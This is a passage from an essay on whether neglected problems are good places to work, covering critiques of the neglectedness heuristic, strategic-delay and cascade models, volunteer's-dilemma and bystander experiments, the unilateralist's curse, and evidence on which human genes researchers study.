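If other people chose at random, the number of workers on each problem is no evidence about *u*. Her estimates are 10/10 = 1 for the quiet problem and 10/100 = 0.1 for the busy one, and the heuristic holds in full. The same is true if others chose carefully but by values unrelated to hers.

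Now suppose that other people have some information she lacks and share some of her values. They will tend to have joined problems where *u* is high and avoided those where it is low. If *u* averages −4 for problems like the quiet one and +4 for problems like the busy one, her estimates become 6/10 = 0.6 and 14/100 = 0.14. The quiet problem is still better, but by a factor of about four instead of ten.

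sbehmer argues that if two problems look identical to someone choosing between them and one gets far more funding, the funders may have noticed something she hasn't. A defender might say that the heuristic was meant only for problems of equal importance and tractability, but sbehmer replies that she can judge whether they are equal only by what she can see.

In sbehmer's extreme case, where the other donors share her values and know *u* as well as P, every funded problem ends up with the same marginal value. If one more worker does 0.2 units of good on each problem, the quiet problem's true value must be 2, because 2/10 = 0.2, and the busy problem's must be 20. The heuristic is useless for choosing among funded problems in this case, because effort is exactly proportional to value. sbehmer thinks that choosing among GiveWell's top charities may be close to this.

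These donors needn't be better informed than she is overall. But if they knew only what she knows, they would have given equal effort to two problems that look the same to her. A large gap in effort therefore means they know something she doesn't, or that chance, error or different values produced it.

sbehmer argues that the correlation between neglectedness and marginal value turns negative once we include problems that get nothing. The logarithmic curve can't show this, because it makes the first unit of effort infinitely valuable, so perfect donors would put something into every problem. We can allow for unfunded problems by setting the marginal value to V/(*r* + 10) instead, so that the first worker on a problem achieves V/10. If donors stop when the marginal value of every funded problem is 0.2, the result is as follows.

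| True value V | Workers on the problem | Value of one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

One more worker does the same amount of good on any funded problem, however many people already work on it. One more worker would do the least good on the problems with no workers, which is why the donors left them empty. In this world, a newcomer who looked for an empty field would do at most half as much good as one who joined any existing field.

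In the comments on his post *Against neglectedness*, Arepo noticed a tension in the usual explanation for diminishing returns, which is that people take the best opportunities first. If people are sensible enough to choose the best tasks within a field, they should also be sensible enough to choose the best fields, and then a crowd would be a sign that a field is good. One commenter replied that people think much harder about what to do within a cause than about which cause to join. This seems true of most careers. For example, an immunologist carefully compares immunology projects but has probably never compared immunology with nuclear security.

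Another commenter, on sbehmer's post, pointed out that a project may have little funding because few people have examined it, in which case *u* is as likely to be good as bad.

sbehmer also draws a conclusion about scoring. When 80,000 Hours rated problems, its tractability scores were nearly the same for all of them, which gave neglected problems a large advantage in the totals. If other people are even partly informed, neglected problems should on average get lower scores for importance or tractability than they would on appearances alone.

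### How large is the correction?

A single number can express how much other people's effort reveals. Suppose that, among problems that look alike to the chooser, true importance rises on average as *r* to the power *a*. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value is then proportional to

$$\frac{r^a}{r} = r^{a-1}$$

If *a* = 0, effort carries no information, and if *a* = 1, a problem with a hundred times the effort really is a hundred times as important. With other curves the exponent is *a* − η. The table gives the value of an extra worker on the quiet problem, divided by the value on the busy one, when the busy one has 100 times the effort. (The gap between mirror bacteria and AI alignment and control is about this size.)

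| How importance rises with effort | Logarithmic returns (η = 1) | Square-root returns (η = 0.5) | η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 100 | 10 | 5.6 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.56 |
| *a* = 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

In the first column, neglect is an advantage whenever *a* is below 1. In the other two, the threshold is lower, and a middling value of *a* is enough to cancel or reverse the advantage. A person can go from a factor of 100 to no advantage without any extreme change in assumptions, by moving from logarithmic to square-root returns and deciding that others are moderately well informed.

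We can get a rough idea of *a* by asking why some problems attract more effort than others. Suppose people aim to put in effort in proportion to true importance, but fashion and luck then multiply the result by a random factor. If the logarithms of importance and of this factor are normally distributed and independent, *a* equals the share of the variance in log effort that importance accounts for. An *a* of 0.5 means that importance and the random factor contribute equally to that variance. I would be surprised if *a* were close to 0 for problems that compete for the same informed funders, but it could easily be small for unrelated problems that no one has ever compared.

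### Choosing by differences in values

sbehmer's model also suggests something better than counting workers. If a chooser can name a reason for neglect that meets Matta's condition of independence, and can predict how much effort it costs each problem, she can rank problems by the predicted shortage instead of the actual one. The predicted shortage contains no hidden information about *u*, so she gets back the full advantage that she would have if others had chosen at random. The reason sbehmer uses is a difference in values.

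80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) sets out Paul Christiano's argument that someone who cares about an outcome K times as much as society does should expect work on it to be about K times as effective as other work, all else equal. Suppose society is indifferent between sparing ten animals from a year of suffering and providing some basket of other goods, and either option costs $100. A donor who cares ten times as much about animals values sparing one animal as much as the whole basket. Her $100 spares ten animals, which by her values is worth ten baskets.

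The table below combines this with the logarithmic curve to show what counting workers leaves out. In this example, society allocates its workers so that adding one to any problem does 0.2 units of good by society's values.

| Problem | Value V to society | Value V to the donor | Workers | Value of one more worker to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
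| C | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

Problems B and C are equally neglected, but an extra worker does ten times as much good on B. C has few workers because it is small, and B has few because other people don't value what the donor values.

The argument has limits, most of which 80,000 Hours points out. It applies only to opportunities that society almost takes, and those that nobody would consider might be arbitrarily bad. This makes it hard to use the argument to justify entering an empty field. Potential contributors should also compare themselves with the least enthusiastic person who still contributes to the cause, since a few people who care intensely may already have taken the best opportunities. A donor who cares far more about insects than the public does should therefore compare herself with the people who already fund work on insects.

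K must also reflect a real difference in values. Karnofsky suggested that the public's indifference can be partly a sign that the donor has made a mistake. If it is, the predicted shortage is no longer independent of *u*, and the donor should expect less than K.

### Objections to the formula

In *Against neglectedness*, Arepo mainly objects that the three-factor formula has redundant parts. Its terms cancel to leave good done per extra person or dollar, so he says one could just as well multiply and divide by any unrelated quantity. A commenter replied that the cancelling terms are useful because we can rarely measure good done per dollar, which is what we want to know, but we can often look up how much money a disease gets and compare that with the funding for another disease.

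The formula is an identity, so it is true by definition and can't by itself show where to work. It becomes a substantive claim only with the added assumption that tractability stays about the same as a field grows, which is the logarithmic curve again. If that assumption holds, tractability can't vary very widely between solvable problems. Suppose doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10 per cent chance of solving it. A problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, for the same chance, and few problems that people seriously consider seem that intractable. Total effort can easily differ between problems by a factor of 10,000, so neglectedness can be the main factor in a ranking.

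Arepo also objects that the neglectedness factor depends on other people's contributions. A gift of $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 is an increase of 0.1 per cent, while a gift of $200 to one that has received $1 million is an increase of 0.02 per cent. The factor is lower even though the gift is twice as large. 80,000 Hours told him that the tractability term is an elasticity, meaning a ratio of percentage changes, and he answered that a new label doesn't help. His objection to the factor is weak because the factor is defined per extra dollar, so the size of the gift shouldn't affect it, and a measure of crowding should depend on what others have given.

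He is more persuasive about what the count includes. Some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others campaign against it, but the formula adds both groups to *r* as though they were working together. He also found that only four of 76 animal charities on a list of those based in Britain seemed to focus on factory farming. Someone who judged the field by its total budget would conclude that it was crowded and overlook how few charities worked on factory farming. A narrower count solves this problem, provided that the estimate of importance covers the same narrower area.

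Differences between people can matter more than any of this. Arepo thinks that a few unusual people solve most problems, so it makes more sense to evaluate a person and a cause together than a cause alone. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which it thinks can change the value of a cause by a factor of up to 100.

Multiplying estimates of the factors also gives the wrong answer when the factors are uncertain and related to each other. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being solved, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize always comes with the nearly impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success,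 about one half, gives $250 instead. Neglected problems could be like this if the important ones are those nobody knows how to approach.

Finally, Arepo points out that the formula divides by zero when nobody is working on a problem. The reply in the comments was that the formula works well when a contribution is small compared with what is already there, as most people's are most of the time, and that one can use absolute amounts for an empty field. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that the first person to work on a problem can't use the formula and needs to know what the curve looks like near the beginning.

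### Increasing returns

When work on a problem is just beginning, the second worker may achieve more than the first. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, imagine a farmer who needs to move a lump of hardened magma too heavy for one person. Alone she achieves nothing, but when her wife joins her, they move it. If the farmer judged future workers by the first one's results, she would never hire anybody and the magma would stay in her field.

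They argue that campaigns to change social norms often work like this. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years because a family that gave it up alone would harm its daughters' chances of marriage. It ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Passing a law is similar, since the votes that bring a bill to 49 per cent achieve nothing unless a few more follow.

Côté and Steuwer's theoretical remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over all the orders in which the group could have formed. The two farmers then get equal credit for the lump. Côté and Steuwer admit that using it requires far more information than donors normally have. The first farmer also can't learn from it whether anyone will help her, since it only divides the credit for a success.

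Arepo argues that diminishing returns are irrelevant to problems that yield almost all of their value at the end, such as eradicating a disease or developing a vaccine, because every hour of necessary work on them is equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt's threshold model is a good answer, because it describes such a problem and still gives logarithmic returns in expectation. Nobody knows in advance which hour will be the last one needed, and the chance that it is the next one falls as more hours are worked.

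The answer works only if the difficulty is unknown across orders of magnitude, and in that case a group that joins is unlikely to make the difference. Suppose others will put 100 worker-years into a problem and a group could add another 100. If its best guess is that the problem needs 150, the group might conclude that success depends entirely on its joining. But if the difficulty could be anything from 10 to 1,000,000 worker-years, doubling the effort adds only about 6 percentage points to the chance of success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends a "moderate fatalism" about such problems, in which people expect not to make the difference but think the small chance is worth the effort.

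Increasing returns can also persist for longer in charity than in business. sbehmer notes that a firm whose costs fall as it grows can expand and undercut its rivals until its returns diminish. A research institute that would become more efficient as it grew has to persuade donors to fund its growth, and they may never learn about the potential gains. But a commenter notes that very good returns can't continue indefinitely. There may be a few chances to save a life for $100, but there can't be trillions of dollars' worth of them, because that would save more people than exist.

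Feng uses solar power to argue that a crowded field can still be the better investment. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Further spending also lowers costs and builds up related industries. The example shows that a large budget doesn't mean the work is nearly finished, but it is weaker evidence of increasing returns. Costs typically fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so each extra panel lowers the cost of later ones by less than the panel before it did, although more buyers benefit from each reduction.

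### Set-up costs

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding several animal welfare issues that seemingly nobody was working on, including fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he saw this purely as an advantage, but then he considered what starting would involve. There was no earlier research to build on, everyone in a new organisation would be a beginner, and supporters would have to learn to care about something they had never heard of. A funder of suicide hotlines, by contrast, could give money to organisations that already knew how to run them.

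To see how this changes the choice, suppose a new field does no good until people have spent 5 worker-years setting it up, after which the total good done is 10 ln(*r*/5) units. An established field reliably does 0.5 units of good per worker-year.

| Worker-years available | Good done in the new field | Good done in the established field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 10.3 | 7 |
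| 50 | 23.0 | 25 |

A person with five years to give should join the established field unless she expects others to follow her into the new one. A team with 14 worker-years should start the new field. A funder with 50 should put 20 worker-years into the new field and 30 into the established one, for a total of about 28.9. So whether a problem is too neglected depends partly on how much the newcomer can contribute. One commenter on Šimčikas's post proposed that the framework account for this by measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size, instead of for one extra person or dollar.

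Another commenter asked whether set-up costs were just another name for low tractability. Šimčikas agreed that the formula remains true by definition, but he found it confusing for new causes and thought it was easier to think directly about what he could do and what might result. A third commenter suggested that expertise from other animal campaigns would carry over and reduce these costs. Šimčikas thought this was only partly true. Experience of lobbying for new laws would be useful, but campaigns against companies work when the company has a public reputation and customers who care about animals, which bait suppliers mostly lack.

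He calls set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, because the first people to work on a cause also learn whether it is promising. This information is often valuable, though a cause no one works on isn't always the best place to look for it. A commenter on sbehmer's post gave the example of mass deworming, which is already well funded although the evidence for it is disputed. A study showing that deworming doesn't work could lead donors to move all that money elsewhere, while an equally good study of an obscure idea might influence nobody.

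Set-up costs can also leave a good project without any supporters. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten people choosing among ten projects, each of which needs all ten of them. They would be happy with any project as long as they all chose the same one. But if each person looks for the project where one more person would do the most good, none looks worth joining. One solution is a funding platform that collects pledges and returns the money if a project misses its target.

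In the example of the new field, the first five worker-years do no good by themselves. The sixth does 1.8 units, more than any later one, so a worker does the most good by joining just after someone else has finished the set-up work.

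## Why everyone may wait: models and laboratory experiments

A researcher has a reason to wait if they can do the most good by joining a field just after someone else has set it up. If everyone who knows about the problem reasons this way, the field stays empty even though each of them thinks the problem may be important. An outsider who sees no one working on the problem might conclude that everyone who knew about it had looked into it and rejected it. How wrong this conclusion is depends on why they are waiting.

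### Waiting to see what others do

In 1994 the economists Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale published a model of strategic delay, in which people put off acting so that they can learn from what others do. Their example is a recession that may be ending. Some firms come across a promising investment, and the more firms have one, the more likely it is that the economy has recovered and the investments will be profitable. A firm can see whether the others invest, but not what they have found. It can invest now, or wait a period and watch. Later profits are worth less, but waiting might save the firm from a loss.

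If every firm with an opportunity invested immediately, any one of them would usually do better to wait and watch the others. If they all waited, a firm would learn nothing by waiting and might as well invest. So unless waiting is very costly, each firm invests with a probability between zero and one that makes investing and waiting equally good.

Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2012), in *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games*, used a version with simple numbers. A project returns 10 or nothing with equal probability, and investing costs 6.5. Each of two players privately gets good or bad news about the project, and the news is right 70 per cent of the time. Each round of waiting shrinks profits by 10 per cent. A player with bad news expects a return of 3 and stays out. A player with good news expects a return of 7, so investing at once earns her 0.5 on average.

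Now suppose she waits, and that the other player invests at once with probability *q* if he has good news.

- The chance that he has good news too is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so she sees him invest with probability 0.58*q*.
- Two pieces of good news raise her expected return to about 8.45. She then invests, for a profit of 1.95.
- If he does nothing, her expected return falls below the cost, and she stays out.

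Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.58*q* × 1.95, or about 1.02*q*. This equals 0.5 when *q* is about 0.49, so a player with good news invests at once only about half the time.

If both players have good news, there is a 26 per cent chance that both wait. Each then sees the other do nothing and lowers her estimate of the return from 7 to 6.42, which is less than the cost, so neither ever invests. If they had shared their news, both would have expected a return of 8.45.

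Adding players makes this worse. With ten players, each has nine others to learn from, and the probability that a player with good news invests at once drops to 0.071. If the project is good, about seven of the ten will have good news, yet there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody invests, compared with 43 per cent when there are two players. Chamley and Gale showed that in large groups the rate of investment stops depending on the number of players, so extra players only add to the number who delay. They also found that when the group is large and players lose little by waiting, they almost never invest in a bad project but may miss a good one.

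The length of a period, the time people need to see what others have done and respond, also matters. When periods are very short, waiting for one more reduces the profit by almost nothing, and the game ends quickly, sometimes because investment has collapsed. When they are long, waiting reduces the profit by more than the information is worth. In the two-player example, everyone with good news would invest immediately if waiting one period reduced the profit by more than about 56 per cent. So a researcher who would have to wait three years for her colleagues' papers has less reason to hold back than one who will hear about their plans next week.

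### Following the people who went first

Inaction can also spread when nobody is waiting. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. At some point it becomes sensible for everyone to ignore their own evidence.

Suppose ten players consider the same project in a fixed order. The first has bad news and declines. The second has good news, but she can work out that the first had bad news. The two signals cancel, so she expects a return of only 5 and also declines. She would have declined whatever her news was, so the third player learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All ten decline because the first one did, even if the other nine have good news.

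The table shows how much an outsider learns from seeing that none of the ten invested, if she starts out thinking the project is equally likely to be good or worthless.

| How the ten players decide | Chance that nobody invests in a good project | Chance that nobody invests in a worthless one | Probability that the project is good if nobody invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, each on her own evidence | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
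| In a fixed order, seeing earlier choices | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Whenever they like, so that they can wait | 60% | 81% | 43% |

The evidence and the players' ability are the same in every row. In the top row, a project nobody wants is almost certainly worthless. In the middle row, the outsider learns exactly as much from ten refusals as from one. In the bottom row, she should hardly change her mind. A sceptic who says that hundreds of clever people have passed a problem by is assuming something like the top row, and needs a reason to think those people judged it separately.

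Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether cascades happen. Each subject privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then publicly guessed which urn it came from and was paid if the guess was right. When the first few guesses agreed, later subjects did best to follow them, whatever draw they had seen, and cascades formed in most of those rounds. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and also saw substantial cascades.

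But people don't follow each other as readily as the theory implies. Ivanov and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Georg Weizsäcker, in which subjects generally gave too little weight to what others had done. This lowers the subjects' earnings but helps outsiders, because someone who sticks to her own evidence reveals it through her choice.

### Do people really delay?

Ivanov and colleagues had 270 students at Ohio State University play the waiting game for money, in groups of two or ten. In the version described above, players with good news should have invested at once 49 per cent of the time in pairs and 7 per cent of the time in groups of ten. They did so 38 per cent of the time in pairs and 39 per cent in groups of ten. The students did delay, but they didn't delay more when there were more people to learn from.

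In theory, about 70 per cent of the groups of ten should have had no investment in the first round, but only 7 of 48 did. Silence was therefore much stronger evidence against the project than the theory predicts. If we put the students' actual rates into the calculation behind the table, a first round in which none of the ten invests lowers the probability that the project is good from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. The fall would have been far larger if everyone had acted on her own evidence.

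The students were cautious once play was under way. In a group of ten, a player with good news who had waited should have invested after seeing one or two others do so, but the typical student needed to see five or six.

In these games, people learn only from what others choose. In real life they can also see how it turns out, which is a further reason to wait. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, gives the example of Werner Forssmann, a young German doctor who in 1929 secretly pushed a thin tube along a vein from his arm into his own heart. Doctors had worked out the basic method decades earlier and tried it on animals, but it was widely believed that it would kill a person. Forssmann survived, and later won a Nobel prize for it. In Wagner's model, the first person to act reveals to everyone whether the action was worthwhile. If some people are much better informed than others, the poorly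 informed may end up going first, while the well-informed hold back even though they still expect to gain. The first person to enter a field may therefore not be the one who knows most about it. (Subjects in *Strategic Delay and Rational Imitation in the Laboratory* did the more natural thing. Those with better information moved first, and the others copied them.)

Mermer, Onderstal and Sonnemans (2023), in *Can Communication Mitigate Strategic Delays in Investment Timing?*, ran a similar game with 160 participants in Amsterdam. Each chose a time between 0 and 100 to invest in a project that was equally likely to succeed or fail. Only the earliest investor paid, everyone shared in a success, and the benefit shrank with delay. In theory, the first investment should have come at about 33 in pairs and 43 in groups of four, but it came at 42 in pairs and 22 in groups of four. People chose fairly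 similar times in both group sizes, but the earliest of four choices tends to come sooner than the earliest of two.

When people could talk beforehand, the average delay in pairs fell from 42 to 25. In groups of four it fell only from 22 to 17, a difference that could have been due to chance. The chat was optional, and those who stayed out of it usually planned to let the others pay. On average they earned more than the people who joined in.

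### Leaving it to someone else

In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone knows that acting is worthwhile, unlike in the cases so far, where people held back because they weren't sure. One volunteer is enough to give everyone in a group of *n* people a benefit *b*, but each volunteer loses an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Everyone would rather volunteer than have nobody do it, but would most like someone else to volunteer. *Let George Do It* applies this to a hazard that goes unreported because everyone believes someone else will report it.

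A volunteer always ends up with *b* − *c*. Suppose each person volunteers with probability *p*. Someone who doesn't volunteer gets *b* unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The two choices are equally good when

$$(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{b}$$

The probability that nobody at all volunteers is then

$$(1-p)^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the cost is half the benefit, the chance that no one does the job is 35 per cent in a group of three and rises towards 50 per cent as the group grows. So in theory, larger groups are more likely to leave the job undone. An outsider would also learn little from a group's inaction, because even if many people knew that a problem was important, there would be about an even chance that none of them worked on it.

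Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested this on 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each made one decision. The benefit was 10 euros. These are the results when volunteering cost 5 euros.

| Group size | Predicted share who volunteer | Actual share | Predicted chance of at least one volunteer | Groups with at least one volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% of 33 groups |
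| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | All 6 groups |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | The only group |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | The only group |

The theory's predictions were accurate for groups of three but far off for larger ones, where about a fifth of people volunteered regardless of the group's size. Even when volunteering cost 8 of the 10 euros, 18 per cent of a group of 92 volunteered. The last column isn't strong evidence by itself, because there was only one group of each of the largest sizes. But if a fifth of people volunteer, the chance that nobody in a group of 39 does is about 1 in 6,000.

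Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. One explanation is that some people are much readier to volunteer than others, and a large group is more likely to contain one of them.

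### Bystanders

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had already studied a more dramatic version of the problem in 1968. They were responding to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which almost 40 neighbours had supposedly watched without calling the police. Later researchers found no evidence that so many people had stood by. In the experiment, one subject was in a group with the researchers' assistants, one of whom faked a seizure. The larger the group, the less likely the subject was to report the seizure. Psychologists call this the bystander effect.

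The experiment measured what one person does, so it can't show whether the victim of a real seizure is worse off with more people around. If a lone bystander helps 50 per cent of the time, and each of two bystanders independently helps 30 per cent of the time, the chance that someone helps is 51 per cent with two bystanders, so the victim is no worse off. In an experiment reported in The Psychologist, subjects saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with another participant did. At that rate, two bystanders acting independently would give her about a 12 per cent chance of help. When the man was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent, so she would be better off with two bystanders than with one.

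In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) reviewed the many studies on the subject. According to the summary in *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, they found that the bystander effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the attacker was present and when helping carried a physical risk. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes security-camera footage of public aggression in three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten incidents.

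A neglected research problem is more like the skinny man than the brute. A speculative danger is easy to mistake for no danger, and each specialist who thinks of it can see that her colleagues seem unworried. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately have doubts but take one another's calm as a sign that all is well. They distinguish this from diffusion of responsibility, in which people know that something is wrong but feel that somebody else should deal with it. Public discussion of a danger should reduce pluralistic ignorance but might do nothing about diffusion of responsibility.

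### From strangers in a laboratory to scientists and funders

These experiments are fairly good evidence against the strong claim that sensible people will nearly always leave a problem alone if enough others could take it up. Given clear instructions and real money, people volunteered and invested far more than the equations predict, and large groups nearly always had at least one volunteer. This supports the sceptic. If a few thousand specialists all knew about a danger and any one of them could easily deal with it, we should expect somebody to have done so.

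But the experimenters had already done the hardest part by telling subjects that there was a problem, what solving it was worth and how many others knew. Scientists have to discover all this for themselves. A subject also risks only a few euros and decides in minutes, while a researcher who changes field may give up years of work and harm her career. In the volunteer's dilemma, the volunteer gains more than she gives up, which is seldom true of someone who very slightly lowers a risk to all of humanity.

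The experiment closest to real work is *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025). They hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments for hate speech, without telling them that it was an experiment. They then asked each team for a volunteer to rate 30 more comments, and everyone in the team got a bonus of 90 cents if at least one person agreed. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Most workers had noticed the size of their team, since about 93 per cent could recall it correctly. Among people working alone, 68 per cent agreed to do the extra task for the bonus and 27 per cent agreed to do it for nothing.

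When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the money, team size did make a difference. People seem less calculating about work they think is useful. This suggests that scientists who are convinced a danger is real may not leave it to others as readily as the theory implies, but it isn't evidence about those who haven't been convinced.

The laboratory finding that carries over best is the importance of how many people know about a problem and how willing each of them is to act. Suppose that one specialist in 1,000 would drop her own work for a problem like this. If 200 specialists know about it, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them is working on it, so an outsider can conclude very little from an empty field. If 5,000 know, the chance is below 1 per cent, and an empty field is a bad sign. The number of specialists who have heard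 of the problem matters much more than the size of the profession, and for mirror bacteria that number was small until recently.

Unlike most of these subjects, scientists and funders can also tell each other what they know. The collapse in the two-player game would never happen if both players could show each other their news. Researchers who have noticed the same worrying result can write to one another, provided they aren't too embarrassed to bring it up. A funder can help by paying someone to ask the relevant specialists separately, before any has heard what the others think.

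### When other people's restraint is a warning

The opposite danger is that someone acts when she should have treated other people's inaction as a reason not to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, but each makes some error in judging whether the action would do good. If each acts on her own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and she has probably overestimated the benefits the most.

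Suppose an action has a value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and it keeps rising as the group grows. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, and one release was enough to cause harm. The landowner Thomas Austin released some in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

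A person in this position should ask what the action is probably worth, given that everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when good and bad actions are equally common, and their true values vary about as much as people's errors, someone in a group of two should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and someone in a group of four only if it is above 1. They also suggest simpler rules, such as holding a vote or imagining its result.

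Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour such caution, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this point in reply. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have held people back too much in the past. Strategic delay and cascades could be such pressures. If they already keep too many people from acting, a rule of deferring to the group would make the problem worse.

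For someone thinking of studying a neglected risk, the curse matters most when the work itself could cause the harm. The clearest case is publishing a method for making a dangerous organism, because one person can do it and it can't be reversed. In such cases, other people's silence may also be deliberate. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell no one, and others may well have done the same. An outsider who heard nothing about atomic bombs that year could easily have concluded that no physicist took them seriously.

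The curse hardly applies to reading the literature on a risk or asking an immunologist whether an argument makes sense. If the worry turns out to be baseless, the researcher has mainly lost her own time, and she can stop whenever she likes. Most people who don't work on a neglected problem haven't decided that studying it would be harmful, so they aren't exercising a restraint that she should respect. Still, the one person who thinks a problem is important may be the one who has made the biggest mistake. How much she should discount her own view depends on how many people have assessed the problem and disagreed with her.

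Publishing is a separate decision from investigating. A researcher who has privately concluded that a danger is real can show her analysis to a few people who understand it and ask whether they would release it, in full or with some details left out. If most of them would withhold a particular detail, she should probably withhold it too, even if she is sure they are wrong.

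## Do ignored problems turn out to matter? Evidence from genes and diseases

The calculations so far have used invented figures for how often no one works on an important problem. Real figures would require a complete list of problems, a record of how much work each has had, and a measure of importance that doesn't depend on that work. Biologists come close to having all three for genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and the number of papers on each one is a fair measure of how much work it has had. Biologists can roughly measure a gene's importance by switching it off in an animal and seeing what goes wrong.

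### Why some genes get the attention

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues found that 5 per cent of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications, while 27 per cent had never had a full publication to themselves. To find out why, they collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of nearly 13,000 genes, trained a statistical model on 90 per cent of these genes, and used it to predict the number of papers on each of the rest. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 one no better than chance. With only 15 of the features, the correlation was still 0.61.

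Most of these 15 features plausibly affect how easy it was to study a gene with older methods. For example, biologists could more easily work on a protein that cells make in large amounts and in many tissues. But one of the features is how well people tolerate mutations in the gene, which is partly a sign of the gene's importance. So the model alone can't show that the attention is misplaced.

Researchers also tend to keep studying the same genes. The number of papers on each gene in 2011–2015 correlated at 0.84 with the number in earlier years. The 16 per cent of genes that someone had written about by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Even within a gene family, such as AKT1 and AKT2, the first member tends to have more papers than the second. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on the matching genes in other species, the model's correlation rose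 to 0.87. A gene that nobody has studied in mice, flies or yeast usually hasn't been studied in people either.

In *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014), Pandey, Lu and colleagues looked at about 650 genes that are at least eight times as active in the brain as in other tissues, and so probably matter to the brain. The most-studied 5 per cent accounted for about 68 per cent of the neuroscience papers on these genes, and the least-studied half for 1 per cent. The table compares the best-studied genes in this set with those that neuroscientists have ignored.

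| | Best-studied genes | Ignored genes |
|---|---|---|
| Median year in which the gene entered sequence databases | 1988 | 2002 |
| Average number of matching genes in other species | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Average number of related genes in the same species | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average number of recognised sections ("domains") in the protein | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Pandey and colleagues think the date of discovery is the main difference, and call this a bandwagon effect. The ignored genes were as well connected as the others, meaning that just as many other genes became more or less active along with them. The difference in matching genes was real but accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in attention. The difference in domains is harder to dismiss because the best-studied proteins had more than twice as many, but it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation across all 650 genes. Attention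 might also have partly caused this difference, because biologists learn to recognise domains by studying proteins that have them.

Geneticists probably found the genes with the most obvious effects first, so an early discovery date may itself be a weak sign of importance. But late discovery doesn't fully explain the neglect, because 60 per cent of the ignored genes had been well defined for over a decade. The neglect wasn't ending quickly either. During the 1990s, about 25 of the 650 genes got their first neuroscience paper each year. In the five years before the study, only about six a year did, even though neuroscientists were publishing far more.

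### How much more important are the well-studied genes?

Stoeger and colleagues used two signs of a gene's importance that don't depend on how many papers it has. One is that very few people carry broken copies of the gene, which suggests that losing it does serious harm. The other is a link to a disease or trait in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people with and without it. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show these signs as the least-studied, but received 13 times as much attention. Researchers do favour important genes, but far more than these signs would justify.

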